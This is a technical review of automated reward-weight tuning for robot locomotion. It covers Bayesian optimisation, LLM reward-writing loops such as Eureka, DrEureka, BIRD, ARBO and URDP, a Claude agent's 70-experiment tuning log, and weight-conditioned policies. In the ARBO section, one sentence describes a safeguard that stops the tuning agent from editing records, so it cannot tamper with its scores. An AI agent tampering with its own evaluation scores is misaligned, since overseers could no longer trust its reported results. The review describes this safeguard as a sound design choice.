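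### Simulated and real rankings

A tuning program doesn't need accurate scores as long as the scores rank the policies correctly. Lupu and colleagues checked the simulated ranking on a 1.2 kg four-legged robot with eight motors. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation with SAC under various learning settings and picked ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly between 13 and 23 cm/s. They then ran each policy on the real robot for ten minutes.

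All ten policies walked in the right direction, but they ranked differently on the robot than in simulation. The fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot, so a team that deployed only that policy would have missed five better ones.

The reward in this experiment was progress in the commanded direction, which was also the task metric. There were no penalty terms to weight, so better weights couldn't have fixed the order, which was wrong because the simulator differed from the robot.

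Varying the simulated physics during training usually helps policies transfer to a real robot, but the team didn't do this, which made the test harder. The robot also trailed a power cable, and nobody stepped in when the robot got tangled in it, so the cable may explain some of the change in the rankings. Still, that change is a good reason to test several of a search's best policies on the robot, not just the top one.

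### Bayesian optimisation

Hardware tests are slow, so a search that uses them can run only a few trials. Bayesian optimisation is designed for this. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next trial.

The usual model is a Gaussian process. For any untested weight, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested weights and large far from them. The method then calculates the expected improvement, which is how much the next trial should beat the best score so far on average, counting a worse result as zero:

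EI = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ

Here μ is the predicted score and σ its standard deviation. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first part of the formula is larger for weights with a high predicted score, and the second is larger for weights whose score is uncertain.

Here is an invented example with one weight, the torque penalty, and a task metric out of 100:

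| Torque weight | Score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 55 | Walks roughly |
| 0.0002 | 70 | Walks fairly well |
| 0.002 | 20 | Barely moves |

The model needs some starting assumptions. Suppose that before any trials it expects a score of 50 with a standard deviation of 20. It also needs a measure of how similar two weights are:

similarity = exp(−2d²)

where d is the difference between their base-10 logarithms. Weights that differ by a factor of two have a similarity of 0.83, and weights that differ by a factor of ten have a similarity of 0.14. The predicted score for a new weight is then

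50 + 1.73s₁ + 24.27s₂ − 33.29s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are its similarities to the three tested weights. The coefficients are the ones that make the curve pass through all three observed scores. For a weight of 0.0001, the similarities are 0.376, 0.834 and 0.034, so the prediction is 50 + 0.65 + 20.25 − 1.13, or 69.8.

The same calculation for five candidates gives:

| Candidate weight | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
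|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 50.2 | 19.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.00006 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.00015 | 71.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.0006 | 46.2 | 11.8 | 0.1 |

The method would try 0.0001 next, although 0.00015 has a higher predicted score. The predicted score for 0.00015 is about the same as for 0.0002 and has fairly low uncertainty, so there's little to gain from testing it. After the trial, the method adds the new score to the data, refits the model and repeats the calculation.

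This model assumes that similar weights give similar scores. Walking rewards often break that assumption, because a small increase in a penalty can make the robot stop walking. The same weights also give different scores when trained with different seeds, so the model needs a noise term, which this example leaves out. With fifteen weights, the tested points are much farther apart, so the model needs many more trials before its predictions are useful.

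### Searches over quadruped weights

*Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* used a grid search over speed and torque weights, testing 28 combinations for ANYmal and 16 for a 260 kg robot. It trained all of a robot's combinations side by side in one simulation, with 146 copies of ANYmal for each combination, for up to 3,000 rounds. Running a grid search this way takes little computation, but each policy learns from far fewer simulated robots than usual.

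ANYmal's best gait scores were near the middle of the grid, in about the same place on rough ground and on stairs. The heavy robot's scores instead dropped sharply. At the lowest speed weight, it learned to stand still regardless of the torque weight.

The paper attributes this to the torque penalty, but the torque weight went as low as 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively no penalty. If the robot stood still even then, something else was probably responsible, such as the fixed penalty on joint motion. The heavy robot's grid also had only four torque weights across 18 orders of magnitude, so most were probably too small to matter. The paper reports no gain over hand-tuned weights and no tests on a real robot.

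MORSE, which matched the hand-tuned weights on the simulated Unitree A1, follows a gradient. Xie and colleagues estimate how the trained policy would change if a weight changed, and how the success rate would change with the policy. Multiplying the two shows which direction to move the weights. On simpler simulated robots, they also tried using Bayesian optimisation to choose which weights MORSE should jump to when it got stuck. This did worse than their own method, which picks unfamiliar weights.

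All of the MORSE experiments were in simulation too, but Xie and colleagues suggest a way to prepare for hardware. They search for weights in a simulator with little random variation, where training is easier, then train the final policy with those weights and more variation. In a test on a simulated drone, the weights from eight searches did about as well as the hand-tuned reward once the drone's mass and starting pose varied. This is encouraging, but a drone has no feet, so it avoids the contact errors that cause much of the trouble for walking robots.

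### DrEureka: safety terms and simulator variation

Domain randomisation varies the simulated physics during training. The policy trains with different friction, masses and motor strengths, so it can't depend on any one version of the simulator. The engineer has to choose the ranges, but *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model (GPT-4) to choose them and to write the reward.

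The method has three steps:

1. The language model writes several reward functions as code. A program trains a policy with each one in simulation and reports the scores, and the model revises the best.
2. The program varies one physical setting at a time and records the range over which the best policy still works.
3. The language model picks narrower ranges within those limits, and the program trains new policies with them.

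The scores in step 1 measured only how well the simulated robot kept to its target speed. Ma and colleagues expected this to favour rewards without safety terms, because a robot can often score higher in simulation by straining its motors. They therefore told the language model that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. These instructions led the model to include safety terms.

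The team tested the policies on a real Unitree Go1, which had to run along a 5-metre track at 2 m/s:

| Reward | Simulator variation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no safety instruction | None | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Language model, with safety instruction | Ranges designed by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Language model, with safety instruction | Ranges from steps 2 and 3, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
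| Language model, with safety instruction | Ranges chosen without step 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Designed by people | Ranges designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

Comparing the first two rows is the fairest test of the safety terms, because neither policy trained with varied physics. The robot covered most of the track with the safety instruction but didn't walk at all without it.

The second to fifth rows used the same reward, but average speed varied from 0.09 to 1.66 m/s. When the language model chose the ranges without the results of step 2, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky, dangerous way, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection. An engineer who saw only those policies might have raised the smoothness weight, even though the same reward worked well with other ranges. It's difficult to judge reward weights on hardware without knowing how the simulator varied during training.

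The reported 34 per cent gain in speed over the human design is less informative, because the human-designed reward trained a policy to follow many different speeds, while DrEureka's policies learned only one. Ma and colleagues say that how the two designs rank matters less than the fact that both worked.

The winning reward multiplies its terms. As long as every joint stays within its limits, it simplifies to

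r = exp(−(speed error + 5 × height error + 5 × tilt error + 0.1 × change in action))

The numbers in the exponent act as weights. A height error of 1 cm lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.05 m/s or a change in action of 0.5. If any joint goes outside its limits, the reward for that step is zero, in effect a very large penalty. The language model had to choose suitable values for these numbers, as a person tuning by hand would.

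For a second task, in which the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, the instructions told the language model to keep the safety weights small and to set any torque weight near 0.00001. In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds, with a person holding a strap in case it fell.

Ma and colleagues could not reliably pick the best of their 16 policies in simulation, because they had trained each one under different conditions. They ran all 16 on the robot instead, and the fastest averaged 1.83 m/s.

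### Using hardware scores to choose weights

The obvious next step is to use scores from the real robot to guide the search. People already do this by hand. The Cassie team, for example, saw the real robot's pelvis shake and wrote a new reward to stop the shaking. No published study seems to have automated this feedback for reward weights.

The closest work tunes the ranges over which the simulator's parameters vary, rather than reward weights. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) introduced BayRn, which trains a policy, tests it on the real system and uses the result to choose the next ranges. Ma and colleagues ran BayRn on the Go1 with their own reward held fixed. It took 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and the final policy ran at 1.28 m/s. A similar search with a different optimiser took 10 hours and reached 1.46 m/s. Both searches used feedback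 from the robot but still did worse than the average DrEureka policy. The same procedure could search over reward weights instead of ranges.

Other researchers have used hardware scores to tune controllers directly. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) tuned pendulum controllers with 70 rounds of Bayesian optimisation on the real device. *Virtual vs. Real* (2017) describes a version of Bayesian optimisation that can use both simulated and physical trials, so it needs less time on the real system. In *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024), using a simulator more than halved the number of robot trials needed to reach 80 per cent of the maximum reward.

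These searches avoid the main burden of tuning a reward, which is having to train another policy to see how a new weight affects the robot. When a program changes a controller's own settings, it can test the new controller immediately.

### Why PRISM needs no retraining

In *PRISM*, Dan, Hurova and colleagues (2026) show how much easier tuning gets without a training step. Their system controls two robot arms that carry objects together, using a planner instead of a trained policy. The planner simulates many possible movements, scores each with a weighted sum of costs, and carries out the start of the best plan, repeating this 10 to 16 times a second. The costs cover things like collisions, tilting and distance to the goal, and they need balancing just as reward terms do. The tray-moving task has eleven weights, and a change to any of them takes effect in the next plan.

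Dan and colleagues tuned the weights with Bayesian optimisation in simulation. Each trial was a single attempt at the task from a random starting position, scored by a fixed formula for collisions, poor coordination and failure. They ran 1,000 trials per task, which took between 3 and 9 hours on one GPU, or about 11 to 32 seconds per trial. The success rates in simulation rose on all four tasks:

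| Task | Hand-tuned weights | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a ball | 75% | 100% |
| Handing over a cube | 60% | 95% |
| Moving a tray | 45% | 90% |
| Lifting a box | 45% | 80% |

The method returns the weights with the lowest cost in any single attempt. With 1,000 random starting positions, that low cost may be partly due to an easy start, so retesting the best few sets of weights would be safer. The system also worked on two real arms, but the success rates come from simulation, so they don't show how much the tuning helped on hardware.

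Tuning a walking robot's reward with the same 1,000 trials would take much longer. At 20 minutes of training each, the trials would take nearly two weeks on one GPU. Testing every policy on the robot for ten minutes would add 167 hours of walking.

A smaller search is more realistic. Thirty trials, each with 20 minutes of training and a ten-minute test, would take 15 hours, including five hours of walking. That may be enough to tune one or two weights with Bayesian optimisation, so computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody seems to have done it. Someone also has to supervise and repair the robot, and a search that tries unfamiliar weights will sometimes produce violent policies like the ones that tripped the Go1's motor protection. A sensible program would first check each policy's torques and foot impacts in simulation and avoid running the worst policies on the robot.

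Training directly on the robot would avoid the simulator's errors. Lupu and colleagues trained their small robot for 80 minutes per run, and it learned to walk in all five runs with SAC. They first had to multiply the reward by 100, because SAC learned poorly on the robot at the original scale. Testing 30 sets of weights this way would take 40 hours. Another option is to fine-tune a policy already trained in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs on real hardware, including a Unitree Go1, so a well-equipped lab could do a few dozen.

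Engineers can also use hardware data to correct the simulator instead of feeding it directly into the search. *An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a loop that records a policy on the real robot, replays the same actions in simulation and adjusts the simulator's physical settings until the simulated and real results match more closely. This is useful for reward tuning because a more accurate simulator makes the scores of all sets of weights tested afterwards more accurate, whereas a hardware score applies to only one set. The correction is most reliable for movements like the recorded ones, though, so a search that arrives at a very different gait would need new recordings.

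## Language-model agents that tune rewards

Most of the search programs described so far can only change the numbers in a reward that a person has written. A language-model agent can read a training log, guess what went wrong, edit any part of the code and start another run, much as an engineer does when tuning by hand. It can also add a missing reward term or notice that the simulator has frozen.

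### Seventy experiments on one quadruped

The most detailed published log of such an agent is *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, by Nimesh Khandelwal and Shakti Gupta. They used Anthropic's Claude inside a coding tool that let it edit files, run commands and manage jobs on four GPUs. Claude's task was to get a simulated twelve-joint quadruped, the DHAV1, to follow speed commands on rough ground. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 waves, using the results of each wave to plan the next.

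The first six waves revealed little about the weights. Training started badly because the posture penalties cancelled out most of the tracking reward. The agent reduced them, for example by cutting the tilt penalty from −5 to −1, and the robot explored more. But the simulator kept freezing partway through runs. The agent tried simulating fewer robots, which only delayed the freezes. In wave 6 it found that runs froze on terrain with boxes or stair-like shapes and finished on smoother slopes and bumps. A weight search would have given the frozen runs low scores, as if their weights were at fault.

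In wave 7 the agent read a public codebase for quadrupeds and copied four reward terms from it. One rewards the robot for moving diagonally opposite legs together, as in a trot (its weight is the "gait weight" below). Another penalises differences in air time. When the agent also tried harsh penalties, the robot fell over in every episode. The table shows the main runs from wave 7 on, with the tracking weights for speed and turning written as a pair.

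| Wave | Main change | Total reward | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Height and tilt penalties of −10, contact-force penalty of −0.1 | −0.85 | Always fell |
| 8 | Moderate penalties, stronger gait reward, tracking weights 5/2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | Tracking weights 7/3.5, gait weight 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Gait weight cut to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 10 | Height penalty raised to −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
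| 11 | Gait weight 0.5, height and tilt penalties of −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Air-time variance penalty raised from −4 to −6 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Tracking weights 8/4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| 14 | Gait weight cut to 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |

The agent tried seven gait weights between 0 and 2.5, and 0.5 gave the lowest error. Stronger stability penalties helped up to −10 and hurt at −12. No run in the last two waves beat the best run from wave 12.

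Height and tilt penalties of −10 were part of the mix that stopped the robot learning in wave 7, but they were also part of the best reward four waves later. The contact-force penalty probably explains the difference. In the best run, its weight was −0.01 and it subtracted about 0.4 from the reward, while the tracking terms added about 8.7. At the wave 7 weight of −0.1, the same gait would have lost about 4, nearly half the tracking reward, and a robot that was still stumbling would have lost more because it hits the ground harder. The tracking weights had also increased since wave 7. Someone who read only the wave 7 results could have wrongly ruled out a height penalty of −10.

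### Why the highest reward went with worse tracking

The run with the highest total reward in the table, 174.1, had a larger speed error than any other run listed from wave 9 onwards. Its tracking weights were 8/7 of their previous values, so a robot that behaved exactly as before would have earned 14 per cent more tracking reward. The total rose by 13.5 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from the larger weights.

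Khandelwal and Gupta describe a simple check, dividing each term's logged contribution by its weight. For speed tracking, the result was about 0.88 in both wave 8 and wave 9, although the total reward had risen by about a third.

Raising the tracking weights may even have made tracking worse, because multiplying them by 8/7 is in principle the same as cutting all the other weights by an eighth, including the stability penalties that seemed to help. The worse tracking could also be due to chance.

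Chance is hard to rule out for any result in this table. Khandelwal and Gupta report that five runs on three GPUs reproduced the best result. The two runs with full figures match exactly, at 153.4 for reward and 0.263 for speed error. Runs with different random seeds would rarely agree that well, so these probably shared a seed. In that case, they show that the set-up is repeatable but not how much the error varies between seeds, and the difference between 0.263 and 0.271 could be due to chance. The two changes in wave 10 are also described as improvements, though the run in wave 9 had already reached 0.27.

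### The human's part

Khandelwal and Gupta chose the broad topic of each phase, and the agent worked out the details. They also told the agent to consult existing codebases for rough-terrain settings. The two most useful steps, the smoother terrain and the four copied terms, both came from such a codebase, so the agent shares credit for them with Khandelwal and Gupta.

The agent made some good decisions within those limits. It killed frozen runs to free GPUs, and it backed off from harsh penalties after the robot failed to learn. It also moved effort away from a second training method, HIM, whose robots survived most episodes by standing still. HIM's speed error stayed above 1.4, a problem that survival alone would not have revealed.

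This single project shows that an agent can run the tuning loop for dozens of experiments and end up with a much better policy than it started with. Because there was no comparison group, it can't show whether the agent was faster than a graduate student or beat random search over the same weights once the terrain was fixed. The project also used no real robot, and its main metric was speed error, so the quality of the final gait is largely unknown.

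### Eureka's loop

Language models were writing rewards well before agents could run whole projects. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that most later methods follow:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy with each one and scores it with the task metric.
3. The program takes the best reward and lists how the value of each of its terms changed during training.
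4. GPT-4 uses that list to write 16 new versions.

For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each, a total of 400 trainings. GPT-4 could change a number, change the form of a term or add a new term. The list of term values gives GPT-4 the same kind of information that an engineer gets from per-term reward curves.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. That is 24 tasks, and the count seems to include some ties. The learning settings had been tuned for the human rewards, so if anything the comparison favoured the humans. DrEureka, the version that trained the real Go1, added safety instructions and simulator variation to the same loop.

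### BIRD: six methods with the same budget

Many variants of Eureka followed, usually tested with different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them in one framework. The paper compares six methods on 21 simulated tasks, mostly robot arms and simple walkers, plus care robots and a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

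REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of only the current best, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of the training.

The team then switched on 30 design choices one at a time, across three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

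- keeping the checkpoint with the highest total reward from each training run, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the training feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

The first can compare total rewards safely because every checkpoint in a run was scored with the same weights. This wouldn't hold under a penalty curriculum, which changes the weights during training.

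Several more elaborate ideas, including some of the team's own, made no clear difference. Consistent with this, a fairly simple configuration and a close variant of it took the top two places overall. The team settled on that configuration after trying 24, starting from RDA, one of the six methods. RDA, which Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the benchmark's score with a vision-language model's rating of images from each rollout.

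Six of the nine tasks in the ablation used a robot arm, and none used a quadruped or a humanoid. The closest to a walking robot was a one-legged hopper. The four choices are easy enough to try on a legged robot, but there is little evidence that they help on one.

### Later rounds mostly adjust coefficients

BIRD also found that each extra round brought less improvement. The paper's explanation is that most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights.

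This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The team measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, on a scale where 0 means that both lead to the same best policies. On the robot-arm tasks, three methods started at about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. The rewards could still have changed a great deal while staying about equally far from the benchmark's. The measurement also doesn't separate the effect of new terms from that of new weights.

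More rounds still helped on some tasks. The team compared generating 16 rewards in a single round with splitting them into two rounds of eight, four rounds of four and so on. The split hardly mattered on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, which were harder to solve, the single round did worst, so feedback from earlier training runs helped there.

The bigger problem was the benchmark's reward, which the searches were optimising. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies reached 75 per cent of that reward but looked unnatural. To find out whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the team wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a similar reward. Because the reward itself was at fault, a better search would only have exploited it more efficiently.

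Having a model watch the videos doesn't fully solve this. The vision-language model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's were for low-scoring policies, but its average error nearly doubled for high-scoring ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap may come from the benchmark, for the reason just given. But a model that can't tell a good gait from a very good one is of little use late in tuning, when most remaining choices are between decent gaits.

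### ARBO: an agent that reads every past trial

Eureka's prompt contains only the best reward from the previous round. Other methods keep more, but still use a fixed rule to select what goes into the language model's prompt. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang examined searches by one such method on seven two-handed manipulation tasks. Of 684 rewards, 77 per cent neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Each of these took a full training run but gave the search almost no information.

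The ARBO system gives an agent a folder containing the code, the score, a curve for each term and any error message for every reward tried so far. The agent searches these files with ordinary command-line tools, writes notes on what might be going wrong, and then writes the next batch of rewards. A separate program runs the training and scoring. The agent can't run that program or edit its records, so it can't tamper with the scores.

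A fixed schedule, rather than the agent, determines when to start afresh. The agent tries new designs for the first five rounds and then refines the best one. After 20 rounds without progress, it has to try new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li, Tan and Wang's locomotion tasks used two robots, the quadruped ANYmal-D and the biped Cassie, each on flat and rough ground. ARBO and five other methods each tried 72 rewards per task. Average training time per reward ranged from 67 minutes (Cassie, flat) to 114 minutes (ANYmal-D, rough), so training 72 in a row would take 80 to 137 hours. The score combined the error in following speed and turning commands with a penalty for falls.

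ARBO took the lead early and kept it, but the other methods had achieved most of the same improvement by the end. Its advantage was much larger on ten two-handed tasks, where its success rate averaged 92 per cent, compared with 79 for Eureka, the next best method. On a power-grid task with very sparse feedback, most of the other methods never completed a scenario. Reading the full history seems to matter most when it is hard to tell from the score alone what went wrong. A walking robot's tracking error is fairly informative, so a simpler method may be enough if there's time for all 72 training runs.

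The agent read about 177,000 tokens (pieces of text) per reward on the manipulation tasks, 45 times as many as Eureka. That may be worthwhile when a training run takes over an hour. ARBO also needs a capable language model. It gained almost nothing with one that couldn't reason step by step before answering.

The locomotion score leaves out torque, smoothness and foot impacts. Li, Tan and Wang acknowledge that their agent receives only text and can miss unnatural movement.

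### When a language model should set the numbers

If later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, an ordinary numerical optimiser could take over from the language model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give evidence for doing so in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*. They reran Eureka on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, which include a quadruped, and performance dropped from one round to the next in 23 per cent of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the weights. On one task it kept switching between the same few settings and never settled.

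Their own method, URDP, splits the work. The language model chooses the terms, and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights. To save trials, the optimiser also uses a measure of how sure the language model is about each term. The model writes several rewards, and a term that appears in most of them gets a low uncertainty U. The optimiser then multiplies the expected improvement of any new set of weights by

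exp(−Σ U(w − w*)²)

where the sum runs over the terms, w is a term's new weight and w* is its best weight so far. Suppose seven of eight rewards include speed tracking and only one includes foot slip, so that U is 0.125 and 0.875. Moving the tracking weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.88, and moving the slip weight by 1 multiplies it by 0.42. The search therefore stays closer to the best known weight for unusual terms.

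This formula depends on the units. A torque weight could rise from 0.0002 to 0.002, enough to change the gait completely, and the factor would still be almost 1. Anyone using it on a walking reward would first have to rescale the weights, probably by taking their logarithms.

In one comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the split but had the language model choose the weights as well. With the same number of training runs, the language model did worse than Bayesian optimisation on all three sets of tasks. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better results from Bayesian optimisation. However, its optimiser tunes each reward term independently, which could miss improvements that need two weights to change together.

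A test outside robotics shows more clearly why. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 settings of a small language model. Each trial took five minutes, and each method got 24 hours and three repeats. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better. It started at 0.991.

| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
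| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 |

CMA-ES and TPE are standard numerical optimisers. CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess, and shifts and reshapes that distribution after each set of results. The language model in the first row took steps between trials only a tenth the size of those of CMA-ES, and it did worse than random search. Two other language-model methods had the opposite problem. They ran out of memory in about half of their trials, roughly as often as random search, even though they had a record of every earlier crash. The equivalent in reward tuning would be to keep proposing penalties that make the robot stand still.

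Claude Opus 4.6 performed almost as well as TPE when it could edit the code, and stronger models are now available. The case against letting a language model choose numbers is therefore weaker than the first row suggests. But an optimiser needs very little compute to choose the numbers, so there is little reason not to use one.

The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, but in 30 per cent of trials the language model is given the optimiser's current guess, the shape of its sampling distribution and the recent results, and can substitute its own settings. CMA-ES learns from those trials too. Even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, Centaur beat every method that didn't combine the two.

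### Fitting weights to recorded behaviour

The methods above still need a training run to test each set of weights. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of that training. A language model writes rewards made of separate modules, and the search can swap modules between rewards. The language model also writes five small programs, called critics, that compare pairs of short recordings and vote on which shows better behaviour. *R\** then adjusts the weights so that the better recording gets the higher total reward.

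It does this by preference learning. If two recordings have total rewards G₁ and G₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

1/(1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

Suppose the critics rank a recording that scores 2 above one that scores 3. The current weights give that ranking a probability of only 0.27, so the fit raises the weights on terms where the higher-ranked recording does better and lowers the others. If the recordings already exist, the fit takes seconds or minutes instead of hours. The method is close to Soft-TAC, except that programs written by a language model replace the person who ranks the runs.

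R\* uses only pairs of recordings on which at least three of the five critics agree. If every critic has to pick one recording, at least three will always agree, so the rule can exclude a pair only if critics can also call a tie. All five critics come from the same language model and may miss the same faults. For example, if none of them checks foot impacts, the vote can't show that a robot stamps its feet.

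The evidence for R\* is mixed. It beat Eureka on the eight manipulation tasks in its own paper. Li, Tan and Wang had to rebuild it without the original code, and their version averaged 64 per cent on the two-handed tasks, compared with 79 per cent for Eureka, and failed completely on one of them. BIRD found no consistent advantage either. Fitting weights to recordings may still be a sound idea, because neither comparison tested that step alone.

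Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, adjust the weights while the policy is still training. When the reward's ranking of recent attempts differs from the language model's, a numerical update corrects the weights. This is somewhat like a curriculum, so the final weights may not work as well for a policy trained from scratch.

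For a walking robot, the choice between a language model and an optimiser depends on what is still undecided. A language model is useful for proposing terms, giving each weight a plausible range and working out why a run failed. No optimiser would have traced the DHAV1's frozen runs to the terrain. By wave 10, though, the terms were fixed and the agent was mostly varying a few numbers, such as the gait weight and the height penalty, a task better suited to Bayesian optimisation or even random search.

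## Policies that take the weights as an input

With the methods described so far, an engineer has to retrain the policy to see the effect of new weights. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input, along with the joint angles and the speed command. The weights vary from one training episode to the next. After training, the engineer can change them while the robot is moving and watch the result. A penalty curriculum also changes weights during training, but it produces a policy for one final set.

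### Pareto fronts

A weight-conditioned policy has to learn a whole range of trade-offs. In this invented example, four gaits have scores out of 10 for speed and for saving energy, and the total reward is w × speed + (1 − w) × energy saving:

| Gait | Speed | Energy saving | Total, w = 0.8 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Trot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
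| Slow walk | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Shuffle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One gait dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The trot dominates the shuffle, so there is no reason to choose the shuffle. No gait dominates any of the other three, so those three form the Pareto front.

The trot is on the front, but no value of w selects it. The run's total is 2 + 8w and the slow walk's is 10 − 8w. The larger of the two is never below 6, so one of them always beats the trot. If you plot the two scores against each other, the trot lies below the straight line from the run to the slow walk, and a weighted sum can't select a point there. An engineer who lowered w from 1 to 0 would see the run change abruptly into the slow walk at 0.5. If the trot scored 7 on both, it would win for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

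Dents may be uncommon. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) say in *AMOR* that the front is typically convex in this kind of robot control, meaning that it has no dents. But exponential kernels can create them when two terms conflict. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Booster T1 humanoid with one kernel for following its speed command and another for yielding to a person who pushes or pulls it. The two weights always add up to 2.

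Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s forwards, the pull corresponds to 0.5 m/s backwards, and both kernels have the usual tolerance of 0.25. Standing still earns 0.37 from each kernel, or 0.74 in total for any weights. Fully following whichever of the command or the pull has the larger weight earns at least 1.02, so standing still always earns less. Leng and colleagues' robot still changed its speed gradually as the weights changed, perhaps because the tolerance was looser or because a single network tends to blend neighbouring settings.

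### How AMOR trains one policy for many weights

Alegre and colleagues trained one policy for a simulated humanoid and another for a two-legged robot with 20 joints, both to imitate recorded human movement. The reward has 13 terms in seven groups: upper-body joints, leg joints, ankles, the poses of the hands and feet, body orientation, velocities, and smoothness. Every group also includes a constant bonus for staying upright, so that the policy can't gain by falling early.

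Training works like this:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws seven weights at random. None is negative, they add up to 1, and every such combination is equally likely. They stay fixed for the whole episode.
2. The policy receives the weights along with the robot's state and the movement it has to copy.
3. After each step, the simulator returns seven separate rewards instead of their sum.
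4. The critic, PPO's second network, predicts seven future returns. From these the program calculates seven advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected.
5. The program multiplies each advantage by that episode's weight, adds them up and updates the policy with PPO as usual.

Suppose a sharp leg movement has an advantage of +2 for leg tracking and −3 for smoothness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted total is +1, so PPO makes the movement more likely. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it is −1.5, so PPO makes it less likely. Because the policy takes the weights as an input, it can learn to make the movement under the first weights and avoid it under the second.

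The team still had to set the scale of every term by hand before training, because the seven rewards would otherwise differ too much in size. These scales depended heavily on the character. The scale on changes of action, for example, was 0.00001 for the simulated humanoid and 1.5 for the robot.

Training AMOR took about five days on one GPU for each character. An ordinary PPO policy trained with seven equal weights learned faster and ended with a somewhat higher total reward, even when AMOR used the same weights. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training.

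AMOR also tests the humanoid with 8,192 random sets of weights on three movements, and none of the results dominated another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with seven scores, a result is undominated if it beats each of the others on at least one score. The test also compares AMOR only with itself, so it can't show how close AMOR comes, at each setting, to a policy trained specifically for that setting.

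### Tuning on the real robot

When the two-legged robot performed a dance with equal weights, its joints jittered much more than in simulation. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and brought the real movement closer to the simulated one.

A double pirouette was harder, and an earlier fixed-weight controller couldn't do it. The team changed the reward weights on the robot to learn what each one did, and found that no single set worked for the whole movement. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up enough spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of the turn. Finding these settings took about a day.

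Alegre and colleagues compare that day with the five days of training and conclude that tuning by retraining would be infeasible. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fixed-weight policy trains faster than AMOR. But repeated retraining might never have produced the pirouette, because each policy would have used a single fixed set of weights.

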